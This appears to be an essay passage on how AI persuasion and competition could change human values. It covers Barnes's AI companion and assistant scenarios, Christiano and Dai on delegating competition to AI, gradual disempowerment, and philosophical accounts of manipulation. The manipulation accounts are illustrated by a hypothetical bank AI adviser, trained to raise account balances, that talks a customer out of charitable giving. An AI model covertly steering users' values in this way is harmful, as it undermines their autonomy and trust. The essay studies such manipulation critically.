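Students who had received encouragement kept reading foreign news after the incentives stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. The encouraged students also knew more about censored events, trusted the government less, expected slower economic growth and more often planned to study abroad, though they did not become more likely to protest. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these measures together, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to about the 55th.

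The students had apparently underestimated what they were missing. Fear of the authorities can't have been the main reason they stayed away, since they kept reading once they had started. In an article from the American Economic Association, Yang concluded, "We need to tell people where to look." But whoever tells them where to look also has influence. The researchers steered students towards Western newspapers, which have their own slant, and a government could use the same method to steer people towards its own media.

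The information spread little beyond the students who sought it out. When one of them had learned of a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang estimate from this that censorship could survive even if many more people had free access, because too few would look and those who did would tell too few others. The same estimates imply that censorship would be fragile if all students received the encouragement as well as free access.

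Access to other sources is therefore weak protection for people who don't expect to find anything useful in them. The Chinese textbook affected students who used foreign media as much as those who did not. In Germany, by contrast, children may have heard opposing views from parents and neighbours without having to look for them.

### Time as the bottleneck

Governments have schools and television but have never been able to give each citizen a private tutor in the official ideology. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* that this shortage of personal attention is the main limit on persuasion today. She noted that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. If friends and partners are more persuasive than campaigns because of the hours they spend with someone, an AI could match them just by being good company,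 without superhuman arguments.

Barnes described two ways this might happen. In the first, a company designs an AI companion for a particular person. After some months, she has a 50% chance of having formed an emotional bond with it, and it influences her opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Unlike a partner's opinions, the companion's are entirely under someone else's control.

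The second is an assistant that is consistently right about things its user can check, such as train times or how to mend a tap. Even if he feels no affection for it, he comes to trust it more than his friends on things he can't check, including moral and political questions, where its record doesn't show whether it is reliable. He gets his news from its summaries and finds it too much trouble to switch to another product. Like the Beijing students before anyone encouraged them, he has little reason to wonder what he is missing, because the assistant chooses what he reads.

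Barnes also considered a much stronger kind of persuasion, in which a person is told that an AI may lie to them and show them fake videos, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI succeeds if there is an even chance that the person comes away trusting it more than any other source for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% probability that this would be possible, given about $100 million of dedicated work, at least a year before AI could carry out long-range strategic planning. She gave the companion and the assistant 30% each on the same terms. She called these "very made-up numbers" and expected to revise them.

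The forecast is now five years old, and some of it has come true. Barnes expected conversational AI to be well developed by about now, and AI has since beaten world champions at changing people's minds in typed debates. But her scenarios also depend on how people respond over months, which a debate between strangers can't test. People can also disagree about when AI counts as capable of long-range planning, so her probabilities are hard to score even in hindsight.

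A companion would not have to change anyone's mind permanently. As Barnes pointed out, it only has to bring people back before the last conversation wears off. Suppose that each conversation moves a woman s points towards a view, and that a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. If the effects add up, her total shift just after each conversation settles at

s / (1 − r).

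If each conversation shifts her view by 10 points and 40% of that shift remains after four weeks, close to the share one large experiment found after a month, then with one conversation every four weeks, r is 0.4 and she settles about 17 points from where she started. With one a week, r is about 0.8 and she settles about 49 points away.

These figures are probably far too high. The same formula implies that daily conversations would move her more than 300 points on a 100-point scale, so the effects cannot simply keep adding up. In Velez and colleagues' trial of a covertly persuasive assistant, users who had twice as many persuasive conversations did not move further. The formula also implies that her views would return to normal within months if she stopped talking to the companion, unlike what happened in Germany. Repetition would do more lasting harm if it changed whom she trusts or which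 friends she keeps, because those changes might outlast the companion.

Barnes also saw reasons for doubt. Earlier attempts at extreme persuasion, such as the American MKUltra programme, had little success. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. A company can easily train an AI on what people say just after a chat, but finding out whether the AI has changed what they believe and do months later is much harder. She thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing their own goals.

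### What studies of AI use have measured

Studies of chatbot use over time have so far lasted weeks, not years. In the three-week experiment, a sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder. This is relevant to Barnes's companion scenario because people who find their friends more tiresome may turn to the chatbot more. But the experiment did not test whether participants' values changed.

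The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues is closer to her other scenario. Its tiny effect counts against the idea that whoever controls an assistant automatically controls its users' opinions. The trial is weaker evidence about an assistant that people have relied on for five years, or one that also selects their news.

Sharma and colleagues examined everyday conversations from a single week, so their data can't show how anyone changed over time. The persuasion experiments with the longest follow-up tested the effect of one conversation on opinions about policy. None of these studies followed anyone's values through years of regular use. No one can yet study chatbots the way Voigtländer and Voth studied Nazi schooling, because the first children to grow up with capable chatbots are not yet adults.

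The historical cases are an imperfect substitute for evidence about AI companions. A school teaches a whole class the same thing, so classmates reinforce it, and a dictatorship can silence other voices. A companion talks to one person at a time, and her friends may use different ones or none. But a companion can answer her objections and detect that she is lonely, which a textbook can't do. Better studies could find out which of these differences matters most. A school system that introduces AI tutors district by district would create the same kind of comparison as China's textbook reform, provided that someone surveys the pupils' values before the tutors arrive and continues to do so after the pupils leave school.

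## Competition between groups as a pressure on values

Unlike textbooks or an AI companion's recommendations, competition can change a society's values without anyone choosing a message. Suppose two bakers in one town are equally skilled. One closes on Sundays to be with her children, while the other cares most about his business and opens all week. Ten years later he owns five shops, employs most of the town's bakers and sits on the council. Neither baker's values have changed, but money and influence have moved towards the one who puts work first. If the first baker then starts opening on Sundays to survive, and eventually comes to feel that a day off is a waste, her values have changed too.

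This isn't necessarily corruption, since she might have come to love her work that much on reflection anyway. But the price of bread changed her, and it is a poor guide to how much a Sunday with her children is worth.

### Christiano's case for decoupling

In his 2021 essay, Christiano contrasted deliberation, which helps people become who they want to be, with competition, such as making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to become people who can win, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt whatever ideology spreads best. He expected competition to speed up over the next hundred years as AI systems compete on people's behalf, and he feared it would derail deliberation.

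In Christiano's example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to pause their contest until they had worked out what they wanted. But if Alice's economy kept growing during the pause, she would be stronger when it ended, so the pause would also have to cover any economic development that could give one of them an advantage. Christiano did not dismiss the idea, but he wanted something to rely on in the meantime.

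Decoupling would let the contest continue but keep it from affecting what Alice and Bob conclude. Without AI they can do this only in part. They can compete now and reflect after the contest is over, but years of struggle will have made them different people. With aligned AI, each could appoint a delegate. Alice's AI would make money, fight if necessary and keep her safe, and once she knew what she wanted, she would tell it how to use the influence it had gained. Eventually her own efforts would add so little to the contest that she would lose nothing by staying out of it.

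The plan backfires if the delegates aren't aligned, because Alice's best way to compete might then be to empower an AI with aims of its own. The goals of the most capable AI systems, whatever they were, would then determine the future. Christiano therefore saw alignment as a step towards decoupling. He thought decisions about what to do with the future should not depend on which AI design makes the most money.

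The delegates would also have to know what their owners want. One commenter objected that Alice may not know this herself in a strange enough situation. If Bob's AI offered hers a treaty about a kind of weapon nobody had imagined before, Alice would have to work out her wishes in a hurry during the contest, which is what she appointed a delegate to avoid. The commenter expected such surprises to keep coming, because each side gains by doing what the other hasn't thought of. This is a good reason to expect decoupling to be partial at best, though partial protection could still be worth having.

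Some people would also oppose it. Anyone who can afford a lot of advertising, or whose views come across best in heated arguments, would lose an advantage. So would people who only want something from Earth to spread through the universe, since unrestrained competition tends to give them what they want.

### Why persuasion gets through

An AI delegate can protect Alice from poverty and attack, but isolating her from other people would damage her deliberation, as Dai had recognised. Christiano thought that decoupling fails here because the conversations she needs also let Bob compete. Bob can leave out inconvenient facts, mislead her, or exploit her fears and biases.

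Delegation even makes her a more attractive target for persuasion. Her AI will use everything it has won to pursue whatever she comes to want, so if Bob persuades her to want what he wants, he gains the use of her resources without having to defeat her AI.

Fear of manipulation also does damage. If Alice suspects that Bob is becoming a better manipulator, she has a reason to make herself smarter faster than she thinks wise, perhaps with help from AI that she doesn't yet trust. Another commenter imagined small groups whose members trust one another and go on deliberating well but can't pass on what they learn, because outsiders can't tell an honest insight from an attempt to manipulate them.

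Christiano suggested that Alice and Bob might deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time. They could keep trading but could not really learn from each other. Meeting again would be hard, because each would wonder whether the other had spent the time preparing to take advantage of them. He mentioned remedies he called exotic, such as sharing detailed records of what each had done while apart. He also considered agreements against manipulation, but expected the whole process to be messy.

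### When one side pulls ahead

Alice and Bob also have to settle their disagreements, and the terms each will accept depend on who is winning. Suppose half the world's resources would let either of them achieve 70% of what they hope for, nine tenths would let them achieve 95%, and one tenth only 30%. At the start, each has an even chance of ending up with nine tenths or one tenth. If they compete to the end, each will achieve 62.5% on average, so both would do better to promise an equal split.

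But they talk at a human pace while the competition accelerates. Before they reach an agreement, it becomes clear that Alice will win. An equal split would now take her from 95% to 70%, and Bob has little to offer in return. They can no longer make the bargain they both wanted, although neither has changed their values or behaved badly.

Rushing is a poor solution, since the groups may reach a bargain far from the one they would have reached by careful thought. Christiano proposed that they quickly agree on something much smaller, such as not finding out who is ahead until they have settled their terms. Alternatively, they could agree to divide the resources much later, according to a careful prediction of what they would have decided without knowing who was ahead.

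His strangest suggestion was that Alice, after winning, could simulate what Bob would have done if he had won. If the simulation were good enough, she could not be sure she was the real victor rather than a figure in Bob's simulation of her, so she would have a reason to be generous. Christiano admitted he had no real answer to the problem, but it worried him less than persuasion.

### Values that are a handicap

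Delegation protects Alice's values only if those values don't make her AI worse at competing, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. In a contest between a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI that wants only paperclips, both need resources first. The utilitarian can therefore copy whatever the AI does to get resources, then use them for happiness. Good values are no disadvantage if the people who hold them can copy every strategy in this way.

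In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith listed ways this could fail even if everyone had perfectly aligned AI. Alice may refuse to lie or to use a strategy that causes great suffering. She may need to protect fragile human bodies when her rival has none. Her rival may move faster because it never stops to ask whether its plan is wrong, or may hold values that are easier to talk people into. If Alice cares whether her successors share her values, she also has to check every colony she founds and every new AI she builds, which would slow her expansion relative to a rival that doesn't care.

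Carlsmith distinguishes these handicaps from races that hurt everyone. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both could gain from an agreement. An agreement doesn't help against a rival that wants growth for its own sake, which Carlsmith calls a "locust". A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted paperclips would find that wasteful and might agree to stop, but a locust has no other use for the galaxy.

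Any competition between people may shift values in the same direction, though less strongly. People who love money for its own sake will tend to accumulate more of it than people who want it for their children, and will come to own more of the world's wealth over time.

The obvious remedy is to prevent such values from arising or gaining power. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. A power strong enough to stop such values could become a tyranny or end all experiment and growth. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this prevention.

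Others doubt that competition would destroy so much. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge points out that human values evolved through harsh competition for scarce resources. If competition always destroyed what people care about, it is hard to see how it produced creatures who care about those things. Carlsmith also leaves open the possibility that any sophisticated mind able to reflect on itself is conscious, in which case even a world of locusts would contain plenty of consciousness.

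Millidge's argument refutes the claim that competition always favours empty or cruel values, but it is less reassuring about the future, because what competition rewards depends on the circumstances. Parental love helped our ancestors because human infants need years of care. An AI that can copy itself in a few minutes has no infants to raise, so competition among such systems would give them no similar reason to love their offspring.

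### Ideologies that keep their members

Sets of ideas also compete. *Risks from AI persuasion*, which Barnes based heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, includes his argument about which ideologies grow. People often want to fix their ideology in place and impose it on others, and the ideologies that most encourage this tend to gain followers. Their growth is now limited because children leave the faith, teachings change as they spread, and facts contradict false doctrines. Better persuasion would weaken all these limits, so an ideology's success would depend less on whether it is true and more on how hard its followers work to spread it.

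A simple model shows how much can depend on keeping members. Suppose that a closed group makes up a share s of the population. In each generation it keeps a share r of its own children and converts a share c of everyone else's. If all families are the same size, its share in the next generation is

rs + c(1 − s).

The group stops growing when the children it loses, (1 − r)s, equal the outsiders it gains, c(1 − s). Its long-run share is therefore

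c / (1 − r + c).

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that the group converts 3% of outsiders in each generation and starts with a 9% share, which is what it would have if it kept 70% of its children.

| Children the group keeps | Long-run share | Share after four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9% | 9% |
| 95% | 37.5% | 17% |
| 99% | 75% | 19% |

The group goes from a small minority to a large majority without getting any better at winning converts. If it still lost 30% of its children, it would have to convert 90% of outsiders in every generation to reach the same 75%. In the formula, whether the group's doctrine is good or true matters only so far as it affects who joins and who leaves.

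The last column is reassuring, because after about a century even the group that keeps 99% of its children has only doubled its share. Larger families would make a bigger difference. If members had twice as many children as other people, a group that kept 95% of them would eventually make up about 90% of the population instead of 37.5%.

The model also assumes that nobody else gets better at keeping members, but Barnes expected that others would. Parents who fear that someone else's AI will manipulate their children have a reason to show them only material that matches the family's ideology. Many parents already care whether their children share their politics. In surveys from 2016 that Barnes cites, about 25% of people in Britain and 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy or upset if their child married someone from the opposing political party. A personal AI tutor could give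 such parents far more control than choosing a school does.

If every group sealed itself off like this, conversions would become rare. If the group still kept 99% of its children but converted only 0.3% of outsiders, its long-run share would fall to 23%, and it would take 53 generations, well over a thousand years, to get halfway there. Each group would stay close to its starting size for centuries, whatever the merits of its views. That would be close to lock-in, even though nobody had chosen it. It also resembles one of the outcomes Barnes feared, in which isolated ideological groups can no longer reason or cooperate with one another.

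A commenter on her essay thought this could happen even without charming AI companions. He compared populations to territory that ideologies fight over with censorship and propaganda. He thought that if AI let one censor do the work of hundreds and made propaganda twice as effective, the ideologies with access to AI would take followers from the rest and become more dogmatic.

No one knows whether AI can raise retention this much, and East Germany's control of schools and television did not keep its citizens loyal. Barnes thought past alarms about declining public reasoning had mostly been wrong, and in her middle scenario AI tutors indoctrinate children only slightly better than existing schools do. Like Mercier, she distinguished the beliefs people act on from those they merely profess, often to show which group they belong to. The model shows that a large improvement in retention would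 matter a great deal over several centuries, but it isn't evidence that such an improvement will happen.

### When cultures no longer need productive people

Competition between cultures has also protected people. A culture that left its members starving, or too distracted to work, lost out to cultures whose members could farm, trade and fight. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others argued that AI could remove this protection, because once AI does the work, a culture can spread even if it is bad for the people in it. Their wider argument, which they call gradual disempowerment, is that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover by AI. In Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Duvenaud warns that culture could spread from machine to machine and drift in directions hostile to people. He does not think giving everyone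 a perfectly aligned personal AI would prevent this, because ordinary competition would still drive a race to the bottom.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts the historical point but doubts the conclusion. He argues that even if AI produces most of what people read and watch, people will still decide what to pay for, as long as they keep most of the money. Some will fall for material that exploits their weaknesses, as they already do on TikTok. But they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.

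One reply was that Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture can change what people want to buy. One example was anonymous accounts on American political Twitter whose owners live in India and Pakistan. They influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that the ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence.

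Neither answer settles the matter. Human ownership of an AI does not ensure that anyone is looking after the audience's values, because a company may direct its AI to produce whatever sells, much as people already produce clickbait. And people can learn from others' misfortune only if they can see it. A man addicted to his phone may visibly do worse than his neighbours, but a whole society that has stopped caring about something important may look prosperous and content, and then nobody has a better example to copy.

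Another commenter drew a more hopeful lesson from the aristocrats at the French court, who read Voltaire although he criticised people like them. The commenter suggested that they put up with this because witty writers were scarce and Voltaire was far wittier than anyone on their side. AI could end that scarcity. Even if only 1% of the AI systems that produce culture argued for human interests, they might be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose the message they preferred. This would limit the advantage of the side with more writers, but it would also let people avoid any criticism they dislike. Voltaire's readers may have learned something from him because no flatterer was as witty.

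Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and people gain an advantage by handing control to AI systems that do not fully serve them. People like to believe that what they do is sensible, so they adopt ideologies that justify it, such as that an AI has every right to pursue its own projects, or that what happens in 20 years is not their concern. People who object start fewer AI companies, and those who join in anyway tend to change their minds. The baker who came to despise her day off also changed without anyone setting out to persuade her. Even so, Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

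Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse, but none in which people notice the trend and fight it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects people who depend on the AI industry to form one political bloc and people it has harmed to form another.

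Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, which makes a smooth loss of power less likely. But resistance would not necessarily protect their values. Two hostile blocs would be in the kind of contest that Christiano wanted to keep away from deliberation, and each would reward its most loyal members over its most thoughtful ones.

### Competition as a discipline on thought

Christiano called decoupling "a double-edged sword", because competition also limits how much power foolish people can gain. In his examples, Alice never bothers to think about what her resources are for, Bob's community reasons so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and Charlie is so careless that over a long enough period he will build a dangerous AI or drive himself mad. Ordinarily all three would lose ground to more careful people. If decoupling worked perfectly, they would keep everything they had, and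 the only hope would be for them to come to their senses.

Dai suggested that human deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. Today's standards for good reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment, and in his account they spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. If so, perhaps hardly anyone knows how to maintain such standards once the competitive pressure is gone.

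He also suggested how the standards might decay. People choose their opinions partly as they choose their clothes, to show that they are clever, loyal or well connected. Fashions in clothing change in no particular direction, and fashions in reasoning could do the same. In the past, some groups happened on habits of thought that worked well, and competition spread them. Without competition, nothing would reverse a change for the worse. New technology could unintentionally add to the drift, and Dai thought cable news and social media already had.

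Much of people's thinking and talking is a way of competing for status, jobs and partners. This is a difficulty for the plan to delegate competition to AI systems, and Dai asked what would then motivate people to think. A man who read philosophy partly to impress his friends might stop reading if he no longer needed to impress anyone, or he might read more freely.

The economist Robin Hanson also worries that little now weeds out bad changes in whole cultures. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he argued in a 2024 talk that evolution between species does more to produce good adaptations than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the last two centuries the number of separate cultures has shrunk, and war and famine have become rarer, so failing cultures seldom die out. Change now happens mostly inside a few very large cultures.

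Christiano told Dai he saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. He thought violence or insecure property had been essential in many of the historical cases where societies went badly backwards, and successful decoupling would remove both. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence about permanence, since nobody can see the far future, but he thought the current backsliding was severe. He described local policy debates in which people weighed arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and intelligent acquaintances he could not talk out of believing that the 2020 American election was stolen. These examples show that reasoning can get worse while groups are still competing, so they are not evidence that competition prevents this.

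Dai and Hanson are more persuasive about factual beliefs than about values. Competition between countries, like natural selection, corrects only mistakes that harm the competitor. False beliefs about gunpowder or crop diseases weaken a country, but a mistaken view of the distant future does not, and it may even help if it makes people work harder. Conquest could spread good standards of evidence because they helped people build better ships, but it could just as easily spread a conqueror's cruelty. Competition can therefore improve the factual side of deliberation while distorting judgments about what to value.

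Christiano hoped to keep some of the discipline of competition without its harms. Countries could compete to be good places to live, which is safer than competing in war and still gives them a reason to notice their mistakes. A careful thinker could also ask at each step whether her choice would make her lose in open competition. If so, she could keep it, but she would first think hard about whether she still endorsed it. With this test, Bob's community would have noticed its dysfunction, and the baker could have kept her Sundays.

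### How much value could bad deliberation lose?

Dai asked Christiano what fraction of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate well, for instance because they were persuaded of bad ideas and told their AI systems to lock those ideas in. Dai's own answer was "easily >50%".

Christiano guessed that about 20% of the future's value would be lost. He attributed 10% to easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and thought that competition might halve this loss. He attributed the other 10% to hard failures, most of which competition would not fix. By his estimates, the discipline of competition would save only about 5% of the future's value, which helps explain why he was comfortable with decoupling. If good reasoning depends on competition, as Dai feared, decoupling would lose much more of that value.

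These are guesses, and neither man derived his from a model. They also differ in subject from the estimates in their earlier exchange, which were of the risk that well-motivated AI would corrupt people's values. By 2021 Christiano rated the loss from bad deliberation, broadly understood, as about as important as AI alignment. He thought people were investing between a tenth and a hundredth as much in the problem as in alignment, though he still gave it a lower priority than Dai did.

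Much of the gap depends on whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai remarked that Christiano's numbers implied that almost everyone would eventually "snap out of" them, and asked why he was so confident. The rate of recovery need not be high if there is enough time. For example, if a society with a bad view has a 10% chance of dropping it in each generation, the chance that it holds the view throughout 50 generations is only about 0.5%.

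That result changes if the society can make its view permanent. Suppose in each generation it has a 5% chance of locking the view in, as well as the 10% chance of dropping it. It then has a one in three chance of eventually locking in the bad view, however long it has to reflect. Christiano said that the ability to lock in a poor view was the main source of his first 10%, and one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He therefore favoured limits on some kinds of binding commitment. Dai thought preventing lock-in would not be enough, because a society whose standards of reasoning keep drifting may drop one bad view and then adopt another.

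## How to tell sound deliberation from corrupted deliberation

People can correct bad values only if they can tell which changes of mind to trust, and this is hard even for one person. Suppose Ana has given a tenth of her income to people in poor countries for twenty years because she believes she owes help to strangers in need. Then her bank offers its customers an AI adviser. She talks with it most evenings, at first about her pension and later about whether she owes strangers anything. After a year she concludes that her only duty to them is not to harm them, and she stops giving. She still thinks the money did a lot of good, so her values have changed, not her view of the facts.

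Ana may have reasoned her way out of a mistake, or the adviser may have talked her out of something she was right to care about. She can't tell which from how sure she feels, because she would feel equally sure in both cases.

### Asking her before and after

The simplest test is whether the person would have approved of the change before it began, but this test protects whatever a person already believes. Ana's change fails it, since a description of her present self would have appalled her a year ago. A slave owner's change would also fail if he came to see slavery as wrong, because he too would have rejected his later view in advance.

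Defenders of the test can ask Ana to approve the process instead. She might have said that she was happy to discuss her giving with anyone who argued honestly. Similarly, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a social media platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and its recommender could take the answer into account. Approving a process leaves room for surprises, but a person's answer depends on how the process is described. Ana would probably accept "a year of careful discussion" and refuse "a year with an adviser that talks most customers out of giving", though both might accurately describe the same year.

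Sometimes the earlier self can't know what she is judging. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first condition with the taste of durian, a fruit whose taste no description can convey. Paul (2014) illustrates both conditions by imagining a single chance to become a vampire. People can't know what a vampire's life is like without living it, so they can't work out beforehand how much they would value it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Paul considers the problem "doubly serious" because the experience can also change the preferences by which people would judge it.

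A less exotic, real case is that of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, had himself waterboarded, and quickly changed his mind. He already knew that it was very unpleasant, but he evidently learned something from the experience that the description hadn't taught him. Ana's change depended less on new experience, since she could have read the adviser's arguments in advance. Still, she may have learned over the year what it is like to live without feeling guilty about strangers. Beforehand, she couldn't have told whether that would be a relief from a false burden or the loss of something valuable.

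If we ask Ana afterwards, we get the opposite answer, because she is glad she changed. In Paul's story, all your friends and family have already become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. Their agreement is weak evidence that becoming a vampire is good if the change itself makes people like being vampires.

The same difficulty arises for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. Supporters often say that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) separates nudges that help people get what they already want, or help them with self-control, from nudges that shape what people later prefer. When a nudge shapes later preferences, people may be content with whichever outcome they were steered towards. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul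 and Sunstein (2025) make the same point about transformative choices. They think facts about welfare might settle which outcome is better when people would be content with either, though they accept that whether such different lives can be compared is a serious question.

Combining the two tests doesn't help much. Requiring Ana's approval both before and after would reject nearly every deep change of mind, while accepting either one would allow brainwashing. Her horror beforehand and contentment afterwards fit both the reformed slave owner and the recruit who gave his salary to the group that took him in.

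Ana's later approval would be stronger evidence that the change was sound if it lasted after she stopped talking to the adviser, since the effects of persuasion often fade. Lasting approval would still not be conclusive, because many Germans who grew up under the Nazis still held antisemitic views sixty years later. Regret is more informative than contentment, because Ana could be content whether she had been manipulated or had become wiser, but if she comes to regret the change once she is away from the adviser, something has probably gone wrong.

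### Whether the adviser got round her reason

Another approach is to look at how the adviser influenced her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they define it as trickery, pressure or bypassing reason.

An influence literally bypasses reason if it changes behaviour without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. By that definition, Ana wasn't manipulated, because she deliberated for a year. But victims of guilt trips deliberate too, and most people would call a guilt trip manipulation. If the definition instead covers every influence that isn't strictly rational, it includes too much, such as showing graphic pictures of what smoking does, dressing up for a job interview, or asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what she plans to do.

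In an influential version of this idea, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The standard counterexample is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the parent knows what is going on. Some defenders reply that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, rather than the influence itself, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

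Ana's case is mixed because she knew the adviser was arguing with her but didn't know how the bank had trained it. The bank had used trial and error to make it increase the money customers keep in their accounts, so it did better whenever someone gave less away.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or reason, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous. If the adviser falsely told Ana that most of her donations had been stolen, that was a trick. But the adviser might instead have argued that morality can't demand so much of anyone, and philosophers disagree about whether that argument is good. A critic who calls it a trick because the argument is bad must already have decided that Ana's earlier view was right, which is the point in dispute.

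Some philosophers avoid this problem by relying on the manipulator's own opinion of the reasons. Claudia Mills describes manipulation as passing off reasons as good while knowing they are bad. On that definition, a sincere fanatic never manipulates anyone, and it is unclear what it would mean for the bank's adviser to know that its reasons were bad.

Pressure means attaching a penalty to refusal without making refusal impossible. A doctor applies it by letting a patient see that he will be upset if she turns down a drug, and the adviser could have applied it by turning cold whenever Ana mentioned her charities. Trickery and pressure seem to have little in common, so some philosophers simply list both as kinds of manipulation. Robert Noggle tries to unite them by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. On his account, pressure fits the definition because people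 who give in to it act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work, and treats manipulation as a matter of degree that depends on features such as whether the influence exploits a weakness and whether it is open.

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits AI best. In his view, people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals good reasons to her. The bank's training fits this description because it rewarded any words that kept money in accounts, whether the argument was good or bad. We can call this manipulation without deciding whether the adviser has a mind or whether Ana's new view is mistaken. It does mean that the adviser's success in convincing her is weak evidence for what it told her. But she may still have been right to change her mind, because careless methods sometimes produce sound arguments.

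### Four marks of manipulation by AI

Carroll, Chan and their co-authors were concerned with AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They found that definitions of manipulation draw on four features, none of which is enough on its own to determine whether a system is manipulating someone.

| Mark | In the case of Ana's adviser | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Its training rewards it for changing what she cares about | A system may fail to act on an incentive, or may manipulate without one |
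| Intent | It behaves as if it were planning how its words will affect her savings | Researchers disagree about how to measure this and how much is enough |
| Covertness | She is unaware of how it is trying to change her | Nearly every user is unaware of something about an AI system |
| Harm | She would have been better off without its influence | Someone has to decide what counts as better |

Incentives are the easiest to check, because researchers can draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A system has an incentive to influence a person if a path runs from its actions, through that person's state of mind, to its reward. Here the adviser's words affect what Ana values, her values affect how much she gives away, and her giving affects the balance on which the bank bases the adviser's reward. The bank could break the path by rewarding something that her values don't affect,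 such as correct answers about tax. Manipulation would still be possible, since language models can also pick up manipulative behavior from the novels and web pages in their training data, as Carroll and colleagues note.

Intent in this sense means misleading someone systematically to bring about a result, rather than by chance, and it does not require consciousness. One way to test for it is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the bank retrains a copy of the adviser with a reward that no longer falls when customers give money away. If the copy stops arguing against charity, the original probably argued against it because doing so raised balances. If the copy continues, it may have learned the arguments from its training text.

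Harmful influence does not always involve intent. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts how Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether the chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. After talking with it at length, he became convinced that it was sentient, though Google had never meant it to persuade anyone of that. A definition of harmful influence that requires intent would exclude such cases, but dropping the requirement would bring in accidents.

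Covertness is hard to measure, partly because asking people whether an AI tried to change them may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear which kind of ignorance matters. Ana did not know how the bank had trained the adviser, but hardly anyone knows how the AI systems they use were trained. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), more covertness means more manipulation on average, but covertness should not be relied on as a sign of manipulation in every case.

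*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures its effects by shifts in people's beliefs. That makes sense in an experiment, where the researchers have planted the hidden objective. Outside an experiment, a shift in a user's beliefs isn't enough to tell whether they were manipulated or learned something.

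Whether the adviser harmed Ana depends on what would have happened without it. She might have gone on giving, or her brother-in-law might have talked her out of it over a few dinners. Even if we knew which, she would judge the result differently by her old values than by her new ones, as with the gambling app and the Greek course. Influence can also do good without relying on reasons. When a government makes people opt out of organ donation instead of opting in, many more are registered as donors, largely because changing the default takes effort.

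### Whether she would accept how it happened

The philosopher John Christman has developed an account of autonomy that depends on a value's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an early version, in which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions:

- She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
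- Her lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In a later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers how a person would react if she learned now how a trait of hers developed. His example is a woman who discovers that she is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown the devotion on learning this, it is not autonomous. Disliking the history isn't enough, since a man may think that his parents raised him too strictly and still accept the person he became. A trait fails this test only if the person would be alienated from the trait itself, which for Christman means wanting to reject it and resist its effects.

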